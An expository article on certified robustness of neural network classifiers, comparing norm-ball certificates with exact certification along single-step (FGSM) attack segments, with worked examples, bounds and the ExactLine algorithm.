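# Certified robustness on segments, zonotopes and other regions beyond norm balls, and what it says about single-step gradient attacks

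## Norm balls, single-step attacks and certificates

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning in which researchers prove that a classifier gives the right answer on every input in some region, usually the set of all inputs close to a given one. The field developed in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier that handled the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. The fastest attacks compute one gradient and take one step, so they move the input along a single straight line. That line is a far smaller region than the usual one, and proving that a classifier is safe along it is far easier, though it is less obvious how much such a proof is worth.

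### Scores, margins and ReLU networks

A classifier takes an input, such as an image given as a list of d pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin m(x) at an input x is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so the classifier is right when the margin is positive. Robustness depends on how far the margin can fall when x changes slightly.

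Most work on certification concerns ReLU networks, which alternate two operations. An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, then a ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces each negative number with zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a tiny ReLU network as its running example. The network takes two inputs between 0 and 1, computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, applies a ReLU to each and adds the results. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, neither ReLU changes anything and the output is 2x₁. If x₁ is smaller, the second ReLU gives zero and the output is x₁ + x₂. The whole function therefore consists of two affine pieces that meet along the line x₁ = x₂. Real networks have vastly more pieces, but they too form a surface of flat pieces that meet at creases. The margin is also such a surface,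 with extra creases where the highest-scoring rival class changes.

### Norm balls

Defining "close" requires a measure of distance, and two are common. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance. Between the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the ℓ∞ distance is 2 and the ℓ2 distance is √5, or about 2.24. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. It is round in ℓ2 and a box with sides of length 2ε in ℓ∞, where each coordinate can change by up to ε independently.

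The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms suit different kinds of change. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, illustrates this with a handwritten 7 whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Faint noise over the whole picture fits in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2. A picture with a single bright dot falls outside that ball, because one pixel has changed from 0 to 1 and the ℓ∞ distance is 1. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 would contain it, but would also contain the all-black and all-white images. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1 contains the picture with the dot and lets only a few pixels change that drastically.

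Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for starting with ℓ∞. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, and a sensible classifier should not react to a change smaller than this in every pixel. Researchers soon used much larger radii, and the ℓ∞ ball became a stand-in for "too small to notice". Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, call it a commonly used proxy, because "imperceptible" is hard to define formally. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also used the ℓ∞ ball for images, but named richer measures of perceptual similarity as an important direction for later work. Norm balls are also practical, because the norm and the radius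 ε fix the region's shape and size, so results from different papers are comparable when both match.

A known flaw of the proxy is that two changes to a picture can have the same ℓ∞ size even though only one preserves the true label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that robustness over a ball containing both changes requires a wrong answer on the label-changing one, while a ball small enough to exclude that change also excludes the harmless one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, is less critical, noting that neither norm models human perception perfectly but that each makes the threat mathematically explicit.

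### The fast gradient sign method

Take the simplest case, a two-class classifier with a linear margin m(x) = w·x + b. An attacker may add a perturbation δ whose coordinates all lie between −ε and ε. The margin then changes by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d.

Inside a box the attacker can choose each coordinate separately, and so can minimise each term separately, taking δᵢ = −ε where wᵢ is positive and δᵢ = +ε where it is negative. Each term then contributes −ε|wᵢ|, and no permitted choice does better. The lowest margin anywhere in the ball is

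m(x) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

A linear classifier is safe on the whole ball exactly when its margin at x exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For such a classifier, a single gradient gives both the best possible attack and a full certificate.

To turn this into a recipe for other classifiers, replace w with something that any differentiable model has. The training loss L rises as the margin falls, so in the linear case the gradient of the loss points opposite to w, and the worst perturbation is ε times the sign of that gradient. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

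x_FGSM = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where y is the correct label. With three or more classes the method can miss the worst point even for a linear classifier, since each rival class has its own worst direction and the gradient of the usual loss blends them.

The formula for the lowest margin also explains why tiny changes do so much damage in high dimensions. It sums over all d coordinates, so many small harmful changes add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression model, a linear two-class classifier, that they had trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25.

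For a neural network, FGSM is only an approximation because it replaces the loss with its tangent plane at x. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that this plane can be badly wrong a short distance away if the loss curves sharply. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard stronger attack, takes many smaller steps of size α. It recomputes the gradient before each step and projects the point back into the ball if it has left: xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, and FGSM is the version with one step of size ε from x itself.

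### What attacks and certificates establish

An attack that finds an input with a negative margin proves that the region is unsafe. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats inferring robustness from a failed attack as a logical error, because a heuristic search that finds nothing does not show that every point is safe. People have made this error repeatedly. Raghunathan and colleagues name two early defences, defensive distillation and training on FGSM examples, that did well against the attacks of their day and then failed against stronger ones. Training on FGSM examples can also cause catastrophic overfitting, in which resistance to PGD drops to roughly zero and testing with FGSM does not reveal the failure, as De Palma, Durand and colleagues describe in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024).

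A certificate is a proof that the margin is positive at every point of a stated region. The margin at any point an attack tries in the region is an upper bound on the lowest margin there, whereas a certificate requires a lower bound above zero.

Attacks and certificates also bound robust accuracy over a whole test set. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate, is a lower bound. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with 4.2% error on clean images and proved that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 could push the error above 35%. Its certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 was therefore at least 65%.

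Many papers define a certificate as a proof that the answer stays the same. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a stable answer need not be correct. If a network is confidently wrong at x, it may be possible to certify that it gives the same wrong answer throughout a region around x. Defining the certificate by the margin of the correct class avoids this problem on test data, where the label is known. In deployment the label is unknown, so a certificate of any kind can show only that the answer is stable.

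The other caveat is that proofs are normally about the network as a function of real numbers, but computers run it in floating point, where even the order of a sum can change the result. In double precision with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour changes with such details of the machine, and all the verifiers they tested gave wrong results on them.

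### Exact certification and over-approximation

Methods for producing certificates differ in soundness and completeness. Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if everything it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property. An exact method is both, so it always decides correctly whether a region is safe. Deciding this for ReLU networks on norm balls is NP-complete, and practical methods often give up completeness to save time. They over-approximate by enclosing all the outputs that the region can produce in a larger, simpler set and checking that set instead.

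*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) lists interval bound propagation (IBP) as the least computationally demanding of these methods. IBP tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, which can make its output bounds too loose. An example is the two-input network of Athavale and colleagues on the unit square, which is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0.5). The first neuron lies between 0 and 2. The second lies between −1 and 1, or between 0 and 1 after its ReLU. Adding the intervals puts the output between 0 and 3, but the true maximum is 2, because the output is either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂ and neither can exceed 2 on the square. The IBP bound is too high because the first neuron reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second reaches 1 only at (1, 0), and IBP doesn't record which inputs produce each bound.

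Suppose the margin is 2.5 minus this output. The margin's true minimum over the square is 0.5, so the square is safe, but IBP gives a lower bound of −0.5 and so cannot certify it. Albarghouthi calls this a one-sided check, in which success proves safety but failure may mean either an unsafe point or a loose bound.

### The attack segment and the zonotope

The attack segment is the straight line from x to its FGSM endpoint. It consists of the points x + t·ε·s with t between 0 and 1, where s is the sign of the loss gradient at x. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, analysed such lines from an image to its FGSM version. A line crosses the linear regions of a ReLU network one after another, and they found that restricting the analysis to one dimension makes it both exact and fast.

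Segments and boxes belong to one family of shapes. A zonotope consists of a centre c and some vectors g₁, …, g_k, its generators, and contains every point

c + a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + a_kg_k, with each coefficient aᵢ between −1 and 1.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, describe the same set geometrically, as a sum of line segments. One generator gives a segment. Sliding that segment along a second generator in a new direction sweeps out a parallelogram, and each further generator sweeps the resulting shape along another segment.

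The ℓ∞ ball in d dimensions is a zonotope with centre x and d generators, each of length ε along one coordinate axis. Every coordinate has its own coefficient, so every coordinate moves freely. The attack segment has just one generator, (ε/2)·s, and its centre is the midpoint x + (ε/2)·s. Setting the coefficient to −1 gives x, and setting it to 1 gives the FGSM endpoint. In between, all the coordinates move in lockstep. (An ℓ2 ball is not a zonotope in two or more dimensions, since zonotopes have flat faces, though one can approximate it ever more closely by adding generators.)

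In two dimensions, let x = (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, and let the loss gradient be (3, −0.2). The signs are (1, −1), so the FGSM endpoint is (0.6, 0.4), a corner of the box of radius ε around x. Both coordinates move by the same amount, although one gradient entry is fifteen times the other in magnitude. The segment from x to the endpoint has centre (0.55, 0.45) and generator (0.05, −0.05), while the box has centre (0.5, 0.5) and generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). De Palma and colleagues remark that FGSM systematically lands on a corner, which holds as long as no gradient coordinate is zero. If the second entry were 0, its sign would also be 0, and the endpoint would be (0.6, 0.5), the middle of a side. For an MNIST image, the box has 784 generators and 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, of which the attack segment reaches at most one.

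A certificate covers every subset of its region and nothing outside it. A proof for all points of a ball therefore also holds for any segment inside the ball. Similarly, the ℓ2 ball of radius ε fits inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, so a certificate on the ℓ∞ ball, which is a box, covers the ℓ2 ball. An ℓ2 ball needs radius ε√d to contain the box, which for MNIST is 28 times as large. A certificate on a segment does not establish whether the other corners of the box are safe. Since the margin is continuous, some thin region around the segment must also be safe, but the certificate does not give its width. One unsafe point on the segment makes the whole ball unsafe, along with any other region that contains the point.

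## What a certified segment proves about a single-step attack

FGSM computes its gradient once, at x, so its direction s is the same for every step size. A step of size η ≤ ε lands at x + η·s, the point t = η/ε on the attack segment. A certificate on the segment therefore proves that FGSM from x fails at every step size up to ε. The usual FGSM test tries only the step size ε, so it checks only the segment's endpoint.

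Some attack software searches over step sizes. The version of FGSM in *Foolbox* (2017), a Python library of attacks, looks for the smallest step along s that makes the classifier fail. But it can try only finitely many steps, so it may miss a short stretch where the classifier fails. Sotoudeh and Thakur give an example from ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along one line of inputs the advice was mostly a weak left turn, but their exact method found a stretch of strong left turns that sampling had missed. A segment certificate covers every point on the segment, because a ReLU network is affine between breakpoints and the margin there is easy to bound.

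### The order of four accuracies

Take one network, one radius ε and one labelled test set, and count the share of inputs that pass each of four tests. Certified ball accuracy is certified accuracy with the ball as the region. True ball robustness counts the inputs whose margin is positive on the whole ball, whether or not anyone can prove it. Segment robustness requires a positive margin only on the attack segment, and FGSM accuracy only at the endpoint. Then

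certified ball accuracy ≤ true ball robustness ≤ segment robustness ≤ FGSM accuracy.

A sound verifier certifies the ball around an input x only if the model classifies every point in it correctly. The ball contains the segment, so a model that is correct throughout the ball is also correct along the segment, and therefore at the segment's endpoint, which is the single-step attack's output. Segment robustness also cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the segment includes x.

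If certified ball accuracy is well below true ball robustness, the verifier is too loose. True ball robustness is lower than segment robustness when some inputs are vulnerable only in directions that FGSM does not take. Segment robustness is lower than FGSM accuracy when some inputs are classified correctly at the full FGSM step but misclassified at a smaller step or at x itself. These comparisons assume the same inputs and the same ε, so numbers from different papers may not follow this order.

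The chain is also useful for finding failures. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest checking lines for counterexamples before running a more compute-intensive exact verifier on the full region.

### Examples A and B

Two small classifiers show that the last two inequalities can be strict. Each has two inputs and two classes, with x = (0, 0) and ε = 1, so the ball is the square [−1, 1]².

**Example A** has the margin

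m = 1 − 0.2x₁ − 0.2x₂ − 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5).

At x the ReLU's input is −0.5, so it outputs zero. The gradient of the margin is (−0.2, −0.2), so the loss rises in the direction (1, 1) and the FGSM endpoint is the corner (1, 1). Along the segment x₁ and x₂ stay equal, the ReLU stays at zero, and the margin is 1 − 0.4t. The margin falls only to 0.6, so the segment is safe. But at the corner (1, −1), the ReLU's input is 1.5 and the margin is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. The gradients on the segment don't indicate this failure, because the margin has the same slope all the way along it.

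**Example B** depends only on the average of the inputs. With s = (x₁ + x₂)/2 (here a number, not the sign vector), the margin is

m = 1 − 2s + 8·ReLU(s − 0.8).

FGSM again goes to (1, 1), and on the segment s equals t. The margin falls from 1 to 0 at t = 0.5, reaches −0.6 at t = 0.8, climbs back to 0 at t = 0.9 and ends at 0.6. This classifier passes an FGSM test at ε = 1, although it misclassifies every point with t between 0.5 and 0.9. Real networks can also be right at both ends of a segment and wrong in between. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, measure this as "distortion", the share of images with an error somewhere on the segment among those that the network classifies correctly at both ends. Segment robustness is the share of images that are right at both ends, multiplied by one minus the distortion. They tested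 100 points per segment, so their figures are lower bounds on the distortion.

The examples also show why PGD accuracy can be higher or lower than segment robustness. Accuracy under any attack inside the ball, including PGD, can't be lower than true ball robustness, but the chain doesn't constrain PGD accuracy any further.

In example A, PGD started at x moves along the diagonal and finds no failure. From a uniformly random start, it succeeds if x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.5, because the gradient there leads to the corner (1, −1). This holds for 9/32 of starts (28%), so ten independent starts find the failure 96% of the time. On a test set made of copies of example A, PGD accuracy would therefore be close to zero with enough restarts, while segment robustness would be 100%.

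For example B the order can reverse. If PGD starts from x with steps of 0.25, both coordinates go through 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and then alternate between 0.75 and 1. If only the last point is checked, the classifier fails after seven steps, at 0.75, where the margin is −0.5, but passes after ten, at 1. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, name the fixed step size as one reason why PGD overestimates robustness. Their replacement keeps the best point so far and halves the step when progress stalls. Keeping the best point would be enough to find the failure in example B with steps of 0.25, but with steps of 1 the attack would still alternate between x and (1, 1) and never land in the stretch where the margin is negative.

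### When the endpoint bounds the whole ball

A linear two-class classifier has its lowest margin in the ball at the FGSM endpoint. A nearly linear one should come close, and the local linearity gap makes "nearly" precise. Write ‖v‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and let γ be the largest value over the ball of

|m(z) − m(x) − ∇m(x)·(z − x)|.

Every z in the ball then satisfies

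m(z) ≥ m(x) + ∇m(x)·(z − x) − γ ≥ m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁ − γ.

With two classes the loss is a decreasing function of the margin, so the FGSM endpoint z* is where the tangent plane is lowest, at height m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁. The true margin there is at most γ above the plane:

m(z*) ≤ m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁ + γ.

Combining the two lines gives, for every z in the ball,

m(z) ≥ m(z*) − 2γ.

The factor of 2 appears because the endpoint may lie γ above the plane while some other point lies γ below it. If the endpoint's margin exceeds 2γ, the whole ball is safe. If γ = 0, the ball's minimum margin is the endpoint's margin, so certifying the segment also certifies the ball. In example A, γ is 4.5, so the bound can't certify the ball, which is unsafe. Changing the coefficient from 3 to 0.1 lowers γ to 0.15 and leaves the endpoint's margin at 0.6, so the bound proves that every margin in the ball is at least 0.3.

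γ must be bounded over the whole ball, because the gap along the attack segment alone can be exactly zero, as it is in example A. With a bound over the ball, there is less need for the segment, because m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁ − γ is already a lower bound for the ball and is never worse than m(z*) − 2γ. The inequality explains when FGSM results are informative, but it doesn't provide an easy way to turn a segment certificate into a ball certificate.

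Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, introduced the same quantity for the loss and proved that the loss changes by at most |δ·∇L(x)| + γ under any perturbation δ in the ball. Even a linear classifier has a nonzero gap for the loss, because cross-entropy is a curved function of the margin. They estimated γ with 50 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they found values of around 10 in networks trained against one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 in networks trained against four or more. Because PGD can miss the largest gap, these values are lower bounds on γ, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound.

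For a ReLU network, γ is zero if the whole ball lies in one activation region, a set of inputs on which the same neurons are switched on. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) notes that the linearisation is exact inside such a region. With smooth activations, if the gradient changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance, γ is at most Lε²/2 on an ℓ2 ball of radius ε and at most Ldε²/2 on the box. The factor d makes the box bound much larger. For MNIST at ε = 0.1 it is 3.92L, against 0.005L on the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. A ReLU network has no finite L across a boundary between activation regions where the gradient jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, build certificates from such Taylor remainders and add a second-order version whose remainder shrinks with the cube of the radius. *Scalable Verification of Neural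 Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses a similar method in control theory, combining a first-order expansion with a box that provably contains the error throughout a convex region.

### From gradients along lines to a ball certificate

Raghunathan and colleagues avoid the tangent plane at x altogether. Follow the straight line from x to any point z and add up the slope on the way:

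m(z) = m(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇m(x + t(z − x))·(z − x) dt.

They write this equation for the wrong class's lead, which flips the signs. The equation is exact, even for ReLU networks, whose gradient is undefined only at the creases. In example B, the margin starts at 1, and its slope along the attack segment is −2 for the first 0.8 of the way and +6 for the last 0.2, so the endpoint's margin is 1 − 1.6 + 1.2 = 0.6.

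The identity becomes a certificate because every point of the ball is at the end of such a line, and the line stays inside the ball. No coordinate of z − x exceeds ε in size, so the slope is never below −ε‖∇m‖₁. If G is the largest value of ‖∇m‖₁ anywhere in the ball, then

m(z) ≥ m(x) − εG for every z in the ball.

The formula looks like the one for linear classifiers but differs in where the gradient comes from. FGSM uses ‖∇m(x)‖₁, which is 0.4 in example A. The ball also contains gradients with norm 6, but they lie on lines that the attack never follows. Subtracting the tangent plane from both sides of the identity also shows that the linearity gap γ is at most ε times the largest change in the gradient, measured in the same norm.

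The bounds for the two examples compare as follows.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at the FGSM endpoint | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lowest margin on the segment | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Lowest margin in the ball | −3.5 | −0.6 |
| Linearity gap γ over the ball | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Endpoint margin minus 2γ | −8.4 | −2.6 |
| m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁ − γ | −3.9 | −2.6 |
| m(x) − εG | −5 | −5 |

The last bound is very loose for example B because the function is steepest where it goes uphill, and a norm measures the size of the slope but not its direction.

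Computing G exactly is intractable in general. Raghunathan and colleagues handled networks with one hidden layer, where the gradient depends on the input only through the slopes of the hidden units, each between 0 and 1. They let the slopes take any values in that range, including combinations that no input produces, which can only raise the maximum. This problem resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about splitting a graph in two, so they relaxed it again into a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. The final bound on G does not depend on x, so they computed it once for each pair of classes. To certify an input, they compared its lead over each rival class with ε times the bound for that pair.

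A bound that holds everywhere is loose near any particular input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes certified bounds on a deeper network's rate of change over a chosen input region, and the bounds tightened by many orders of magnitude as the region shrank. Differentiating at the centre gives the slope only at that point, so it doesn't certify anything about the points around it.

### Clipping to the pixel range

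Attacks on images must keep every pixel between 0 and 1. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) does this by clipping each coordinate, which bends the attack's path. Let x = (0.95, 0.5), ε = 0.1 and s = (1, 1). As the step size grows to ε, the clipped attack moves diagonally to (1, 0.55), where the first pixel reaches its maximum, and then straight up to (1, 0.6). The original segment ends at (1.05, 0.6), which is not a valid image, and misses the second half of the path. Certifying the straight segment from x to the clipped endpoint doesn't cover the path either, because FGSM with a step of 0.05 lands on (1, 0.55), which is off that segment.

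We can handle the bent path by certifying each of its straight pieces. In an 8-bit image, every pixel is a whole number of 255ths from its limit. With ε = 8/255, pixels can therefore reach the limit only when t is a multiple of 1/8, so the path has at most seven bends and eight pieces, however many pixels the image has. The ordering of accuracies still holds if we replace the segment with this path and the ball with the part of it inside the pixel range. Croce and Hein define the set the attacker can use in this way. The 2γ bound also holds, because that set is still a box and the tangent plane is still lowest at the clipped endpoint.

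### Random starts and borrowed directions

Tramèr and colleagues proposed a single-step attack that first moves every coordinate of x up or down by α at random, then computes the gradient at the new point x′ and takes a signed step of size ε − α from there. The attack uses only one gradient and its endpoint stays in the ball, but that endpoint is generally far from the segment from x. With d pixels there are 2ᵈ possible starting points, and a certificate for one random draw doesn't cover the others.

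They tested an Inception v3 image classifier trained on single-step adversarial examples, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2. The basic attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class the network ranks least likely. It produced an error rate of 26.6% when started from x and 64.8% when the random move came first. An attack with two gradient steps and no random move reached only 58.3%, so on this network a random direction was a better first step than the gradient. On the same classifier without adversarial training, the random move raised the error rate only from 69.6% to 80.0%. Directions computed on another network also fall outside the certificate. Perturbations computed on Inception v4, a related classifier, produced a 36.3% error rate on the adversarially trained model, higher than the 26.6% from its own gradient.

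A ball certificate covers all of these attacks, but not every attack with a random start. De Palma and colleagues describe N-FGSM, a training method that typically starts from a random point within 2ε of x, takes a step of size ε and does not project back, so its examples can be as far as 3ε from x.

### Other losses and target classes

With more than two classes, the direction s depends on the loss. Let mᵢ be the correct class's lead over rival i, so that the margin is the smallest of the leads, and let pᵢ be the probability that the network gives to rival i. The cross-entropy gradient, which Croce and Hein write out class by class, regroups into

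∇L = −(p₁∇m₁ + p₂∇m₂ + …).

The blend of the rivals' directions is thus weighted by their probabilities. Consider a three-class classifier with linear scores and leads

m₁ = 1 − x₁ + 0.3x₂ and m₂ = 2 − 0.5x₁ − x₂,

again with x = (0, 0) and ε = 1. At x, rival 1 is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable as rival 2. The loss gradient is proportional to (3.22, 0.18), so FGSM heads for (1, 1), where the leads are 0.3 and 0.5, and the whole segment is safe. At (1, −1), however, the lead over rival 1 is −0.3. Now double all the scores. No prediction changes anywhere, but rival 1 becomes 7.39 times as probable as rival 2, the second entry of the gradient turns negative, and FGSM goes straight to the unsafe corner. A segment certificate can thus depend on a scaling of the scores that has no effect on what the classifier does.

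Using the negative margin as the loss, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does, removes the blending and the dependence on scale. The direction then comes from the closest rival at x, which may not be the most dangerous one elsewhere in the ball. Certifying one segment per rival is safer, with each segment in the direction that lowers the lead over that rival fastest on the tangent plane. For linear scores, the endpoints of these segments determine exactly whether the whole ball is robust. For other networks, the 2γ bound applies to each lead with its own gap. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a related failure, in which one term of the loss dominates the gradient and the attack moves in a poor direction even though the gradient is not hidden.

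### Zero and masked gradients

If the computed gradient is zero, its sign is zero too, and the attack segment shrinks to the point x. A certificate on it then proves only that the classifier is right on the clean input. This can happen when a network is very confident, because all the weights pᵢ in the cross-entropy gradient are then tiny and finite-precision arithmetic can round the result to zero. Croce and Hein show this on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient vanished in almost every coordinate, leaving PGD ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged, gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

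Rounding can also distort the direction without making it zero. In 32-bit arithmetic with two classes, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17. Code that multiplies each score's gradient by its softmax weight then drops the correct class's term and keeps only the other class's. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces overestimated robustness to such underflow and rounding, and rescales the scores by the gap between the top two before computing the gradient. Anyone certifying a segment should do the same, because otherwise the segment may follow a direction that a careful attacker would never choose.

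A masked gradient is harder to deal with because it is accurate at x but misleading a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues point out that training on single-step attacks can either make the network robust or make it so curved near the data that the attack produces weak perturbations. The attack segment may be safe in both cases, so certifying it does not show which of the two happened.

Comparing attacks can sometimes reveal obfuscated gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists warning signs, including a single-step attack that beats an iterative one and a success rate that does not grow with the permitted distortion. Example B shows the second sign, because FGSM succeeds at ε = 0.7 and fails at ε = 1. Exact segment checks would miss it, since the segment for a larger ε contains the one for a smaller ε and the share of unsafe segments therefore cannot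 fall. This is a reason to report endpoint results beside segment results. The absence of these warning signs is only weak evidence that gradients are not obfuscated. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five usual signs. Attacks that estimated the gradient by averaging over the noise still broke it.

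## Exact certification along a segment: the algorithm and its cost

Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm, ExactLine, finds every breakpoint on a segment. Checking the margin at those points either certifies the segment or reveals a failure. The algorithm is fast for networks with few layers, regardless of how many pixels the image has. Exact certification on a box is NP-hard, even for a network with one hidden layer.

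### Finding the breakpoints

ExactLine works through the network one layer at a time. It keeps a list of points on the segment, starting with just the two endpoints, and stores each point's position t and the neuron values there.

An affine layer adds no breakpoints. It maps a segment to a segment or a single point and preserves proportions, so the midpoint maps to the midpoint. Fully connected and convolutional layers are affine, and so is batch normalisation after training, since it then only rescales and shifts each value.

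A ReLU layer adds a breakpoint wherever one of its input coordinates crosses zero. Suppose coordinate i equals Qᵢ at one end of a piece and Rᵢ at the other. A fraction α of the way along, it equals Qᵢ + α(Rᵢ − Qᵢ), which is zero at

α = −Qᵢ/(Rᵢ − Qᵢ).

If a coordinate goes from 3 to −1, for example, it crosses zero at α = 3/4. ExactLine adds a breakpoint when the crossing lies strictly between α = 0 and α = 1. Otherwise the neuron stays on or off for the whole piece. A straight line that isn't constant crosses zero at most once, so each neuron adds at most one breakpoint per piece.

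The first ReLU layer maps the segment to a chain of straight pieces in the space of neuron values. At the next layer, ExactLine treats each piece as a new segment and applies the same formula. It then converts each new breakpoint's position on its piece to a position on the original segment. For example, a crossing 60% of the way along the piece from t = 0 to t = 0.25 lies at t = 0.15. This conversion is valid because all the earlier layers together are affine on that piece.

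Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window of neurons, has a breakpoint wherever a different entry becomes the largest. Sotoudeh and Thakur give a version of the algorithm for any piecewise-linear layer. Smooth activations such as tanh have no linear pieces, so the method would have to over-approximate them.

### From breakpoints to a decision

On each piece, every class score is affine in t, so the correct class's lead over each rival is too. An affine function on an interval has its minimum at an endpoint, so each lead is lowest at some point on ExactLine's list. The margin is the smallest of these leads, so it is also lowest at a point on the list.

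The algorithm doesn't need a breakpoint where the closest rival changes, because a change within a piece can only push the margin above the straight line between its end values. For example, if the lead over one rival rises from 0.2 to 1 along a piece while the lead over another falls from 1 to 0.2, the margin is 0.2 at both ends and 0.6 in the middle.

If every margin on the list is positive, the segment is safe. If one is zero or negative, that point is a counterexample, and solving for the margin's zeros on the neighbouring pieces gives the exact interval on which the classifier fails. Example B of the previous section has a single breakpoint, at t = 0.8, where the margin is −0.6, so three evaluations, at 0, 0.8 and 1, are enough to find the failure that the endpoint test missed.

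A network with two ReLU layers shows the whole procedure. Along its segment,

a = ReLU(t − 0.25), b = ReLU(0.75 − t), c = ReLU(a + b − 0.6), margin = 0.2 + 6c.

In the first layer, t − 0.25 crosses zero at t = 0.25 and 0.75 − t crosses zero at t = 0.75, so the segment splits into three pieces. At t = 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, the second layer's input a + b − 0.6 equals 0.15, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.15. On the first piece, the input crosses zero 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 of the way along, at t = 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. On the middle piece, it stays at −0.1. On the last piece, it crosses zero 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 of the way along, at t = 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.85.

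| t | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| b | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Margin | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The lowest margin is 0.2, so the segment is safe. Extending the tangent at t = 0, which has slope −6, would give a margin of −4.9 at t = 1 and make the segment look unsafe. The points 0.25 and 0.75 are breakpoints of the first layer but not of the margin, which is flat from 0.15 to 0.85. Deleting them leaves the shortest possible list, with three pieces.

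Interval bound propagation (IBP) would also certify this segment, because c cannot be negative. It would fail if the margin were 0.5 − c. The true minimum would then be 0.35, at the two ends, but IBP treats a and b as if both could reach 0.75 at the same time. This gives an upper bound of 0.9 on c and a lower bound of −0.4 on the margin.

### ExactLine in use

The stretch of strong left turns that ExactLine found in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network lay on a line along which Sotoudeh and Thakur varied the distance to an aircraft approaching head-on. They then varied the other aircraft's bearing as well, and drew many such lines over one another to form a grid. The grid exposed a region behind the plane where an intruder on the left can trigger a weak left turn, towards the intruder. It also showed patches of strong turns inside areas of weak ones. A plot from sampled points missed most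 of this. Denser sampling would have shown more, but it isn't clear in advance what density is enough. (The grid has a gap of its own, since it covers the lines and not the areas between them.)

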